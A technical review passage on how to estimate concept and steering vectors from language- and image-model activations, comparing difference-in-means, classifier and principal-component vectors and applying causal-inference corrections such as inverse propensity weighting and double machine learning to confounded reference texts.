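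The linear discriminant is closer to the true effect here only because of how the noise is distributed. If the noise in the first coordinate had a variance of 4, tone would be harder to read and the detector would rely more on subject. Its direction would be (2, 2.95), which is 56 degrees from the true effect of (2, 0). The change in noise would not affect the true effect or the difference in means, which would still be (2, 1.8).

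A detector can also give the wrong direction when there is no confounding. Suppose 25 texts fall in each combination of tone and subject, and legal subject matter adds (1, 3) instead of (0, 3). The difference in means is then exactly (2, 0). But subject now also shifts the first coordinate, and the detector uses the second to cancel that shift, which gives a direction of (2, −0.46). This is the tilt that Marks and Tegmark warned about. Steering along it would make a text more formal and less legal.

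Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that image networks need two directions per concept for this reason. A decoding direction shows where in an image the concept is present. Moving the activation along an encoding direction tests how the network's prediction responds to more or less of the concept. They model the activation as αs + βd, where α is the amount of the concept, s is its encoding direction, and βd is a distractor, meaning anything unrelated to the concept. A good decoding direction is perpendicular to d, so it can point well away from s. They assume β is independent of the concept, which rules out confounding. They call the question of how the prediction responds a causal one, but they intervene on the activations and not on the image.

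### Filters and patterns

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, draw the same distinction for concept activation vectors. Their name for a vector that a classifier uses to predict the label from the activations is a filter. A pattern reverses the regression and predicts the activations from the label. For each coordinate, the best-fitting slope is

v = cov(φ, t) / var(t).

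For a label of 0 or 1, this slope is the difference in means, μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the mean of the examples with the concept and μ₀ is the mean of those without it. If a share p of the examples have the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) and the label's variance is p(1 − p), so their ratio is μ₁ − μ₀. In the running example, the covariance is (0.5, 0.45) and the variance is 0.25, which gives (2, 1.8) again.

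If an analyst changes the units of one coordinate, multiplying its value in every activation by 1,000, the pattern's entry for that coordinate grows by a factor of 1,000, as does the concept's effect on it. But the corresponding weight in unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by the same factor, because a smaller weight now produces the same prediction.

To test the vectors on real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a concept and treated the change in activations within each pair as the concept's true effect. They added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and swapped parts of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true change than the filter from a support vector machine was, but the filter was better at telling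 the two kinds of image apart. This is strong evidence that, in practice, the vector that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best describes its effect, because the paired images measure the effect of an actual edit.

The choice of vector also mattered when the researchers tried to repair a network. They had put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in the training data to teach the network to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They then trained it further with a penalty on its sensitivity along the timestamp vector. When every test image had a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy was 28% without the repair, 30 to 37% with four kinds of filter, and 69% with the pattern. Accuracy on clean images fell from 82% to 80%. The pattern's advantage was much smaller in other tests. On the same task, a vision transformer reached 73% with the pattern and 72% with the logistic regression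 filter. For sticking plasters, which occur naturally in the skin images, the pattern gained at most one or two percentage points over the best filter.

A more accurate vector may not be the best way to correct a model, either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared this kind of penalty with other corrections when data were scarce and the misleading correlation was very strong. The most consistent method adds counterfactual images to the training data.

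Pahde and colleagues prove that added noise leaves the pattern unchanged on average if the noise is independent of the label. In the running example, legal subject matter is not independent of the label. Using the pattern corrects the tilt introduced by the classifier but does not remove the confounding in the data.

### When mean differences recover the shift

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, begin with an ideal case in which each pair of texts differs by the same vector v*. The mean of the differences is then v*. Because the differences do not vary, they have no first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variation. A classifier may find roughly the right direction, but its vector can have the wrong length.

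Principal components fail because they give the texts with the concept a total weight of 0, when it should be 1. Let dⱼ be the difference in features for pair j and d̄ the average difference. The first principal component u is the sum of cⱼdⱼ, where cⱼ is proportional to (dⱼ − d̄)·u. These coefficients are the weights on the texts with the concept. They are proportional to deviations from an average, so they add up to zero, and any effect that all pairs share cancels. Suppose editors make 100 texts formal, but accidentally turn ten non-legal texts into legal ones and ten legal texts into non-legal ones. The mean difference is (2, 0), because the mistakes cancel. But the differences vary most along the second coordinate, so the first principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the effect of tone.

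One variant of the method pairs the examples at random, regardless of label. Some pairs then run from formal to casual and others from casual to formal, so tone contributes to the variation in the differences, but so does everything else that varies between the texts. For the 100 texts in the running example, the first principal component of these differences points along (2, 3.8), which is 62 degrees from the true effect.

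Im and Li's theorem covers the general case. It defines the best steering vector v as the one that minimises the average squared distance between the steered negative example, φ(x⁻) + v, and its positive partner, φ(x⁺). This average equals the variance of the differences φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻) plus the squared distance from v to their mean. Since the variance does not depend on v, the best choice is the mean difference. This holds for any distribution of pairs with finite means, including confounded pairs. If we pair the formal and casual texts of the running example at random, (2, 1.8) has the smallest error, because moving a typical casual text onto a typical formal one requires moving it towards law. The mean difference is the effect of tone only if the two texts in each pair differ only in tone and its consequences.

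Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model's multiple-choice answers towards seven behaviours. The mean difference gave the highest average probability of the target answer for all seven. For refusal, this probability was 88% with the mean difference, 79% with the classifier's vector and 64% with the principal component of the differences. In open-ended answers, the mean difference did best for four behaviours and the classifier for three.

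These results depend on both the direction and the length of each vector. Im and Li scaled the principal components to length one and the classifier's vectors to the spread of the data, then chose a multiplier of at most 3 for each method. A vector with a good direction could still have been too short to perform well. Length may also partly explain why, on questions where the model already preferred the target answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, while adding the much shorter classifier vector raised it by 1 to 12. Im and Li's explanation is that the mean difference moves negative examples to where positive ones are, and its definition does not account for examples that are already there.

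### The worst-case argument

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) defend the difference in means in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They use a version of EleutherAI's guarantee about linear predictors, w·φ + b, that predict the labels better than a constant guess does.

The proof first shows that w·δ must be positive, where δ is the difference in means. If it were zero or negative, the predictor's average output would be no higher for examples with the concept than for those without it, and for the usual convex loss functions, such a predictor cannot beat a constant guess. Adding a positive multiple of δ to the activations therefore always raises the output. The proof then shows that for any direction u not parallel to δ, some predictor that meets the condition has a negative w·u, so steering along u would lower its output. Someone who knows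 only the labels and the group means should therefore choose δ.

In the running example, the true effect of tone has direction u = (1, 0). Suppose a predictor has w = (−1, 2), so its output rises with legal subject matter and falls slightly with formality. Since δ = (2, 1.8), w·δ = −2 + 3.6 = 1.6, and this predictor beats a constant guess when suitably scaled. But w·u = −1, so making a text more formal lowers the predictor's output. By the worst-case standard, u is therefore a risky choice and δ is a safe one. The argument does not require confounders to be absent. Choosing δ protects the user against a model that relies on the wrong property by moving the activations towards every property that differs on average between the two groups, including legal subject matter.

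The argument also applies equally to well-matched and badly matched examples. For visual styles, Deng and colleagues used pairs in which the stylised image keeps the content and layout of the original, so the difference in means is probably close to the effect of style. For peace, they subtracted images of conflict from images of peaceful subjects, such as doves, quiet landscapes and handshakes. They expect the subtraction to filter out unrelated visual features, but it removes only those that are equally common in both sets. Landscapes and battlefields probably also differ in colour, setting and number of people.

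### Weighting by the model's output

All the weights so far treat the labels as given. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, use the model's own output instead, in order to find a vector for gender without hand-labelled data. They ask a model which gender a sentence describes and compute a disparity score s, the probability that the next token is a female term minus the probability that it is a male one. Prompts with s above 0.05 form the female set, those below −0.05 form the male set, and the rest are neutral. The vector for the female set is

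Σ s(x) (φ(x) − φ̄₀) / Σ s(x),

where φ̄₀ is the average activation of the neutral prompts. The researchers compute a male vector in the same way, scale both to length one, and subtract. The weights total zero, because each half subtracts the neutral average once. If the two halves had equal lengths before scaling, the neutral prompts would cancel out completely.

The difference in means gives a sentence that barely suggests a woman as much weight as one that leaves no doubt, a problem that disparity weights solve. With disparity weights, the strength of the gender signal along the vector matched the model's answers more closely in six of eight models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the difference in means. When Cyberey and colleagues removed each activation's component along the vector, the typical size of the disparity score fell from 0.65 to 0.32, compared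 with 0.60 for the difference in means. In Ministral-8B, however, the difference in means did slightly better, reducing the typical size from 0.50 to 0.05, compared with 0.07 for disparity weights.

Disparity weights can make confounding worse. Suppose a model tends to treat texts about law as formal. Its disparity score for formality might be 0.9 for formal legal texts and 0.3 for other formal texts, with −0.3 for casual legal texts and −0.9 for other casual ones. Legal texts then have 92% of the weight in the formal group and 8% in the casual group. The resulting direction, (2, 2.5), is 52 degrees from the true effect instead of 42. The method gives more weight to examples that produce a strong answer, whatever the reason, and for gender one reason is a stereotype. The vector therefore does not isolate the effect of changing a person's gender, though it may suit someone who wants to suppress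 stereotyped answers. Noise also affects the weights, because a text whose activations happen to lean towards the concept gets a higher score, so the noise does not average out.

### Weighting by influence

A related weakness is that some texts in a reference dataset contain a word typical of the concept without being much about it, and a plain average counts them in full. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) instead weights each text by its influence, an estimate of how much a little extra training on that text would strengthen the concept in the model's predictions.

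The researchers measure the concept with prompts that have two possible continuations. For example, after a sentence about seeing something "elegant" and "tall" through a window, one continuation mentions a giraffe and the other a cloud. The gradient of the difference in log-probability gives the direction of parameter change that most favours the giraffe continuation over the other. A text has high influence if training on it would move the parameters in a similar direction, after a correction that discounts changes likely to disturb the model's other predictions. The researchers compute a score for each text at each layer, standardise the scores, and convert them into positive weights that add up to one. A temperature setting controls how unequal the weights are, ranging from all the weight on one text to equal weight on every text.

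The weights help determine a map that rescales and shifts each coordinate of the activations. If the map only shifts them, it adds a difference in means, the weighted mean activation of the concept texts minus the unweighted mean activation of the other texts.

Influence weights gave the strongest results for toxicity, a broad concept whose examples have few words in common. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model judged 34% of continuations toxic without steering, 9.5% with a jointly trained map and equal weights, and 1.8% with influence weights. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were the same with both kinds of weights. For seven everyday objects, the gains sometimes came with severe damage to the model. With a simpler map, switching to influence weights raised the share of Gemma's texts that mentioned the object from 71% to 72%, but lowered the MMLU score from 47% to 27%, close to guessing.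 On Llama-3.2-3B, the same change reduced the share from 25% to 3%. Dixon and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal levels of damage to the model, so part of the apparent benefit may come from stronger steering.

An influence score measures the causal effect of training on a text on the model's predictions. It does not balance the reference texts across other properties. If each formal text about law received twice the weight of each other formal text, legal texts would make up 89% of the weight in that group, and the vector would become (2, 2.1). The scores could also happen to give the non-legal texts more weight, which would reduce the error. Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier, because the average effectively uses fewer texts.

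### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared many of these methods on 500 concepts, using 144 training texts per concept and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For the methods that add a vector, they chose the steering strength separately for each concept, so differences in vector length matter much less than in Im and Li's comparison.

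Their detection score is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
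| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Principal component of random pair differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component of concept examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions from unlabelled activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the example answers. Neither method produces a vector that is a weighted average of the reference examples.

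The linear classifier and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high on steering. This result fits the distinction between detecting and describing a concept, and it covers many more concepts than the earlier comparisons. The difference in means was still weak at steering compared with asking the model to include the concept, which scored almost four times as high, and ReFT-r1, which scored more than twice as high. ReFT-r1's higher steering score is not a reason to prefer it as a measure of a concept's effect on the activations, because its training rewards any shift that produces the desired answers.

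The detection scores are weak evidence of how models represent concepts, because a classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma's activations, reached 0.914. The training texts also differed in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, responding to instructions from the one genre (prose, code or mathematics) that suited the concept. The examples without the concept were Gemma's answers to instructions from all three genres. The difference in means for a programming concept therefore includes the difference between code and other text, and every vector includes the difference between GPT-4o-mini's writing and Gemma's. Such imbalances can also make steering worse, as a later AxBench experiment by Xenos and colleagues showed.

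## Weighting to remove the influence of correlated concepts

In the running example, legal texts make up 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the casual ones, which is why the difference in means is (2, 1.8) instead of (2, 0). Reweighting the same 100 texts can make legal texts count for 50% of each group. Under three conditions, the difference in weighted means is then the interventional concept vector.

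### When a weighted average measures an effect

Let φ¹ be the features a text would have if someone had set its tone to formal, and φ⁰ the features it would have if they had set it to casual. For any one text the researcher sees only one of the two. Let Z now stand for all the confounders together, and let e(Z) be the propensity, the probability that a text with confounders Z is formal. The conditions are:

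- The researcher has measured every confounder. Among texts with the same Z, tone is unrelated to φ¹ and φ⁰.
- Overlap holds, so that e(Z) lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every Z that occurs.
- The label matches a well-defined intervention. A text labelled formal has the features φ¹, and a text labelled casual has the features φ⁰.

Overlap can be checked by counting texts, but the other conditions are harder to check. Suppose academics' writing adds 1 to a third coordinate, and academics wrote 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the casual ones within each subject. Weighting by subject alone would then give (2, 0, 0.2), and counting texts by tone and subject would not reveal the error. The third condition fails if "formal" covers several different changes. If half the formal texts also have an official letterhead that adds 1 to the third coordinate, the weighted average is (2, 0, 0.5), which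 is not the effect of making a text formal either with or without the letterhead.

### Deriving the weights

Inverse propensity weighting divides each text's weight by the probability of its observed tone. The derivation takes one coordinate j of the feature vector at a time.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| E[C φⱼ / e(Z)] = E[C φ¹ⱼ / e(Z)] | Only formal texts count, and their features are φ¹ |
| = E[ E[C φ¹ⱼ \| Z] / e(Z) ] | Average within each value of Z first |
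| = E[ E[C \| Z] · E[φ¹ⱼ \| Z] / e(Z) ] | Given Z, tone is unrelated to φ¹ |
| = E[ E[φ¹ⱼ \| Z] ] | E[C \| Z] is e(Z), which overlap keeps above zero |
| = E[φ¹ⱼ] = E[φⱼ \| do(C=1)] | Average over all values of Z |

The same steps with (1 − C)/(1 − e(Z)) give E[φⱼ | do(C=0)]. Subtracting, and replacing expectations with averages over n texts, gives the estimate

v = (1/n) Σ [ Cᵢ/e(Zᵢ) − (1 − Cᵢ)/(1 − e(Zᵢ)) ] φ(xᵢ).

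The bracket does not depend on j, so one propensity model is enough for all the thousands of coordinates, regardless of how the confounders affect each one. Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues (2021) note in *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* that inverse propensity weights are the only weights that give every function of the confounders, linear or not, the same average in the treated group as in the whole population.

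In the running example, 40 of the 50 legal texts are formal, so their propensity is 0.8. For the other texts it is 0.2.

| Texts | Number | Weight on each | Total weight | Mean features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, legal | 40 | 1/(100 × 0.8) = 0.0125 | 0.5 | (2, 3) |
| Formal, not legal | 10 | 1/(100 × 0.2) = 0.05 | 0.5 | (2, 0) |
| Casual, legal | 10 | −1/(100 × 0.2) = −0.05 | −0.5 | (0, 3) |
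| Casual, not legal | 40 | −1/(100 × 0.8) = −0.0125 | −0.5 | (0, 0) |

The first coordinate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the second is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, so the weighted average is (2, 0), the correct value. In the version with an interaction, where formal tone adds (2, 4) to legal texts and (2, 0) to others, the same weights give the average effect, (2, 2).

### The price of the correction

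Unequal weights make an average noisier, because it leans on fewer texts. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted texts that would give the same amount of noise:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size for the formal texts is 1/(40 × 0.0125² + 10 × 0.05²) = 1/0.03125 = 32, and it is the same for the casual texts. The correction therefore reduces precision as much as discarding 18 of the 50 texts in each group would. If the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, its contribution to the standard error rises from 0.2 to 0.25, a small increase compared with the error of 1.8 that the correction removes.

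Weighting reduces the effective sample size sharply as the correlation gets stronger. When a share s of the formal texts and 1 − s of the casual ones are about law, each group's effective sample size is 4s(1 − s) × 50. At s = 0.98 it is about 4, because a single formal text on another subject then carries half the weight of its group. Researchers sometimes cap such extreme weights, but this reintroduces confounding. If that text's weight were capped at 20% of the total for its group, the formal group would again be 80% legal by weight.

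At s = 1, overlap fails and the weights are undefined. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* has an example of this in the model that missed every contradiction. A researcher can then either obtain the missing texts or drop the subjects in which only one tone occurs. Dropping subjects limits the estimate to the remaining texts. With the interaction above, leaving out the legal texts gives (2, 0), which is correct for the texts that remain but not for the whole set.

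### Strata and regression

Comparing formal and casual texts on the same subject gives the same answer. Among legal texts, the formal mean minus the casual mean is (2, 3) − (0, 3) = (2, 0). Among non-legal texts, it is (2, 0) − (0, 0) = (2, 0). The average of these differences, weighted by the number of texts on each subject, is also (2, 0). This procedure is the same calculation as inverse propensity weighting when the researcher estimates each propensity as the share of formal texts within the subject.

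A regression of each coordinate on tone and subject,

φⱼ = a + bC + cZ,

also gives b = 2 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second. This is the reverse of the classifiers in the previous section, which predict the label from the features. The regression's coefficient on tone is itself a weighted sum of the features, in which each text's weight is proportional to C − e(Z), the part of its tone that subject doesn't predict. Here those parts are 0.2 for a formal legal text and 0.8 for another formal text, and dividing by their sum of squares, 16, gives 0.0125 and 0.05, exactly the weights in the table.

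Stratification and regression give different estimates when the effect of tone differs between subjects and the subjects also differ in how evenly they mix the tones. Regression gives more weight to strata with an even mix, because they contain more information about the effect. Suppose 45 of the 50 legal texts are formal, compared with 25 of the 50 others, and formal tone adds (2, 4) to legal texts and (2, 0) to the rest. Stratification gives the average effect, (2, 2). Regression gives the legal texts only 26% of the weight, so its estimate is (2, 1.06). Adding a C·Z term to the regression and averaging the predicted effects over all the texts gives (2, 2) again.

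Stratification becomes impractical as the number of confounders grows. Ten yes-or-no properties define 1,024 strata, and many will be empty. Delzer and Bender describe this difficulty in Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains a network's last layer on a dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. The smallest group limits the size of that dataset, and each extra confounder splits the groups further.

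Permutation weighting does not require explicit groups. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses it to break the link between unwanted concepts and the label a network should predict. The method copies the dataset and randomly shuffles the labels in the copy, so that label and confounder are unrelated there. It then trains a classifier to tell shuffled examples from original ones, and weights each original example by the classifier's odds that it is shuffled. In the running example, shuffling would put about 25 texts in each cell. The odds are 25/40 = 0.625 for formal legal texts and 25/10 = 2.5 for other formal texts, and dividing both by 50 again gives 0.0125 and 0.05. The method can handle many confounders, including continuous ones, but the quality of the weights depends on the classifier.

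### Balancing weights

When propensities are small, small errors in estimating them can cause large errors in the weights. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the example of two units that each have a true propensity of 0.05. If the estimates are 0.01 and 0.09, the first unit gets nine times the weight of the second, though each estimate is off by only 0.04. Researchers usually guard against this by comparing the weighted groups and fitting a new propensity model if the groups still differ.

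Balancing weights skip the propensity model and choose the weights that make the groups match. For the formal texts, they minimise

imbalance² + σ² Σ wᵢ².

The imbalance is the largest gap between the weighted formal texts and the whole dataset on any function of the confounders that the researcher wants to balance. The second term penalises unequal weights, and σ² controls how much. Allowing the formal group to be 55% legal and the casual group 45% would raise the effective sample size from 32 to 36 in each group, but would leave an error of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 in the second coordinate. That error isn't worth accepting here, because the noise hardly shrinks. Allowing some imbalance makes more sense when exact balance would put most of the weight on a few texts.

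The choice of what to balance is an assumption about φ. If a researcher balances the average length of the texts but the features depend on the square of the length, some confounding can remain, because groups with the same average length can still differ in their average squared length.

### Doubly robust estimation and double machine learning

A doubly robust estimate combines weighting with a model of the features. Let m(c, Z) be the predicted feature vector of a text with tone c and confounders Z. The estimate is

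v = (1/n) Σ [ m(1, Zᵢ) − m(0, Zᵢ) + (Cᵢ/e(Zᵢ)) (φ(xᵢ) − m(1, Zᵢ)) − ((1 − Cᵢ)/(1 − e(Zᵢ))) (φ(xᵢ) − m(0, Zᵢ)) ].

The first two terms are the effect the model predicts, and the other two correct it with the weighted prediction errors. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. Suppose the model ignores subject and predicts (2, 2.4) for every formal text and (0, 0.6) for every casual one. The effect it predicts is then (2, 1.8), which is the confounded answer. Its second coordinate is 0.6 too low for formal legal texts and 2.4 too high for other formal texts. With the correct weights, these errors average 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 2.4 = −0.9. The errors for casual texts average 0.9, and subtracting this brings the total correction to −1.8 and the estimate to (2, 0). If the propensities were also wrong, say 0.5 for every text, the correction would be zero and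 the estimate would stay at (2, 1.8).

Double machine learning extends this protection to flexible models such as random forests. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, describe its two ingredients. One is a formula that small errors in the fitted models barely affect, a property called Neyman orthogonality (which has nothing to do with right angles between concept vectors). The doubly robust formula has this property. So does a simpler one, which subtracts from both the tone and the features whatever the confounders predict, and then compares what is left:

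vⱼ = Σ (Cᵢ − e(Zᵢ)) (φⱼ(xᵢ) − ℓⱼ(Zᵢ)) / Σ (Cᵢ − e(Zᵢ))²,

where ℓⱼ(Z) is the predicted value of coordinate j given the confounders alone. Suppose the fitted models are a little too cautious, with propensities of 0.77 and 0.23 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, and with predicted features a tenth of the way towards the overall mean. This formula then gives (2, 0.03). Plain inverse propensity weighting with the same propensities gives (1.91, 0.25). The errors of the two models enter the formula multiplied together, so two small errors leave a very small one.

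The method also uses cross-fitting. The researcher splits the data into parts and makes the predictions for each part with models trained on the others, which prevents a model from fitting the noise in the texts it is correcting. Ahrens and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a related method, which predicts a treatment from 200 outside variables, with the true effect set to zero. With boosted trees and no cross-fitting, the estimates were off by 0.37 on average, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. With cross-fitting, the average error was −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contained the true value.

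Ahrens and colleagues advise against plain inverse propensity weighting with generic machine learning, because it lacks the orthogonality property. With one labelled confounder and plenty of texts in every cell, a researcher can ignore this advice and estimate the propensities by counting the texts in each cell. With many confounders, the doubly robust version is the better default. The simpler formula weights strata by how evenly they mix the tones, as ordinary regression does, so it misses the average effect when the effect varies across strata. Ahrens and colleagues also warn that reasonable choices of learning algorithm can lead to substantively different conclusions, and that no algorithm can determine which variables belong in Z.

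### What to leave out of the adjustment

Adjusting for more properties is not always safer, because a mediator belongs in Z only if the researcher wants the direct effect. On the writing platform where tone influences subject, the weights above give the direct effect, (2, 0), rather than the total effect, (2, 1.8).

Common effects of the concept and another property are riskier to adjust for, because doing so can create confounding in data that had none. Suppose there are 25 texts in each combination of tone and subject, so the difference in means is (2, 0). A magazine prints the texts that are formal, about law, or both, and rejects the rest. Half of the printed formal texts are about law, but all of the printed casual texts are. The difference in means among the printed texts is (2, 1.5) − (0, 3) = (2, −1.5). The same can happen when researchers keep only the texts that a language model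 rates highly, if both the concept and some other property raise the rating.

Activations make poor controls for unlabelled confounders because they contain nearly everything about the text, including the concept. In the running example without noise, the first coordinate is 2 for every formal text and 0 for every casual one, so the propensity given φ(x) is always 1 or 0 and overlap fails. Adjusting for φ(x) would also mean comparing texts with identical features, so the estimated effect of tone on the features would be zero by construction.

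### Removing the concept from the controls

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, where they estimate how a property of a text affects its readers. They use a language model to write replies to council-meeting comments, political advertisements and Reddit posts, and steer it towards a feature such as insults. Steering also changes other properties of the reply, so they want to control for those with a text embedding, a vector summary of the text produced by a separate model. The embedding predicted almost perfectly whether a reply was high or low in the steered feature. A weaker embedding would preserve overlap but miss some confounders.

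Their theory bounds the error that remains when the controls are imperfect. Suppose that, among texts with the same controls, the other properties of high and low texts differ by at most δ on average, and that the outcome changes by at most L for each unit of difference. If overlap holds given those controls, the error in the estimated effect is at most 2Lδ, though their proof gives the tighter bound Lδ. For example, if a response equals 3 for legal texts and 0 for others, L is 3. With no controls, the shares of legal texts differ by δ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so Lδ is 1.8, which equals the error of the difference in means.

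To fix this, they residualise the embedding by subtracting from each coordinate the part that the treatment predicts. A cruder version drops the first principal component, which contained most of the information about the steered feature. They tested both methods on a total of 607,500 generated texts with simulated outcomes and a true average effect of 5. Residualising each coordinate substantially reduced both the bias and the typical error, compared with controlling for the full embedding.

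The simulation favours the remedy, though, because Feldman and colleagues built the outcomes from the residualised embeddings, which makes those embeddings the right controls by design. The running example shows what can go wrong when outcomes are not built this way. Suppose the embedding is the noise-free φ(x), and the response is 3 for legal texts and 0 for others, so that tone has no effect on it. Residualising subtracts (2, 2.4) from every formal text and (0, 0.6) from every casual one. The result is uncorrelated with tone, so adding it to a linear regression leaves the estimated effect of tone at 1.8, the same as with no controls. A flexible model does no better, because the second coordinate now takes a different value in each of the four cells, so tone can be recovered from it. Residualising removes the association between subject and tone, which an adjustment for confounding has to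 use.

Dropping the first principal component is also risky. In the running example with noise of variance 1, it points 62 degrees away from tone, mostly towards legal subject matter, so dropping it would discard most of the information about the confounder. The problem may be milder in Feldman and colleagues' design, where every original text contributes replies to both groups and steering causes much of the variation. For natural texts, controlling for a few labelled properties is safer than controlling for a residualised embedding.

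### Minimal edits and double machine learning

Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, removes the concept from the controls in another way. Sood uses a set of minimal edits, separate from the main data, to estimate the directions in which the concept moves the activations. These are the few directions U along which the differences within the edited pairs are largest. Unlike the principal components in Im and Li's comparison, this calculation doesn't subtract the average difference first, so it keeps any shift that all the pairs share. In the earlier case where editors accidentally changed the subject of 20 texts in 100, it finds (1, 0), the direction of tone, instead of (0, 1).

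Each activation then splits into two parts,

φ(x) = U z(x) + r(x),

where z is the amount of the concept and r is the rest, at right angles to U. Double machine learning estimates the effect of z on an outcome, such as a reader's response, with r and other background variables as controls. In the running example, r is the second coordinate, which still contains all the information about subject. Taking the direction from edits rather than from the confounded texts makes the difference. Residualising on the label would have removed part of that information.

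Sood lists four assumptions: that z is as good as random once r and the background variables are fixed, that the outcome responds roughly linearly to z, that naturally occurring differences in z act like deliberate changes, and that z still varies when the controls are fixed. The last assumption is doubtful for a large model, because r has thousands of coordinates computed from the same text and may contain traces of the concept. Sood also acknowledges that controlling for r could remove part of the effect if r is a mediator, or introduce confounding if r acts like a common effect.

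The proposal usefully includes grounds for rejecting a concept. The researcher should stop if the directions from two halves of the edits disagree, or if they track text length more closely than the concept. Sood has not yet tried the method on data, and it can't improve the concept vector itself. With r held fixed, moving z changes φ along U by definition, so the edits alone determine the direction, and the average edit is the natural estimate of the concept's effect. The double machine learning step is for outcomes outside the representation.

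### Forcing concept vectors to be perpendicular

Some corrections leave the reference weights alone and change the vectors afterwards. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from the differences in means for the 40 attributes in CelebA. Attributes that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, have similar vectors. They adjust all the vectors jointly to minimise

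L = L_CAV + α ‖VVᵀ − I‖²,

where L_CAV measures how well the vectors fit the labelled activations, the rows of V are the concept vectors at unit length, and I is the identity matrix. The second term is zero when every pair is perpendicular.

The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and, on average, still ranked images with an attribute above those without it nearly as well as before. Ranking improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". Ranking became much worse when α was very large. In sample generated images, moving along the original necktie vector added moustaches and glasses as well as a necktie, while moving along the adjusted vector added mainly the necktie.

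They also planted a timestamp in 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and added a white box to about half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without one. A network trained to recognise blond hair learned to rely on the timestamp. Removing the original timestamp vector from its activations slightly improved accuracy on images with timestamps but reduced it on clean ones. When the adjusted vector was removed instead, the network did well on both. Perpendicular vectors are a plausible target here because the timestamp and the box are separate marks.

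Xenos and colleagues propose Contrastive Covariance Steering, which needs labels only for the concepts and none for the confounders. It starts from δₜ, the mean of the target concept's examples minus the average of all the concepts' means. For each concept c it computes a scatter matrix S_c, which records how far that concept's examples lie from the common average in each direction. It then forms

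Aₜ = Sₜ − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts),

where r now sets how heavily to penalise variation in the other concepts. It takes the k leading eigenvectors of Aₜ as the columns of a matrix W, and the steering vector is v = WWᵀδₜ. This discards directions along which the other concepts' examples vary a lot relative to the target's.

They tried it in the planted-topic test described earlier, where the unprojected vector had scored 0.565 before they skewed the topics.

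| Vector, built from the topic-skewed set | Cosine with topic direction | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 0.071 | 0.543 |
| Known topic direction removed | 0 | 0.583 |

The method thus recovered most of the loss without knowing the topics. In the main experiments on AxBench, adding the projection to an ordinary difference in means raised the score by 0.28 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 2, and 23 human raters ranked the methods in the same order as the automatic judge. These results are good evidence that the projection helps steering, but weaker evidence about the concept's effect, because Xenos and colleagues choose k and r by how well the vector steers. The method also needs other concepts to compare with. In the running example, the formal and casual texts have identical scatter matrices, so with r = 1 nothing remains to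 choose directions from.

### When a right angle is a causal correction

Removing a direction from the difference in means gives the concept's effect if the direction is the confounder's own effect and the concept's effect has no component along it. Both conditions hold in the running example if the researcher knows that legal subject matter adds (0, 3). Removing that direction from (2, 1.8) leaves (2, 0).

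But a researcher who estimates the legal direction from the same texts gets (1.2, 3), because most legal texts are formal. Removing this estimated direction leaves a vector along (2, −0.8), which is 22 degrees off on the other side. Rotating the two original estimates apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular leaves tone about 10 degrees off, down from 42. This improvement depends on the symmetry of the example.

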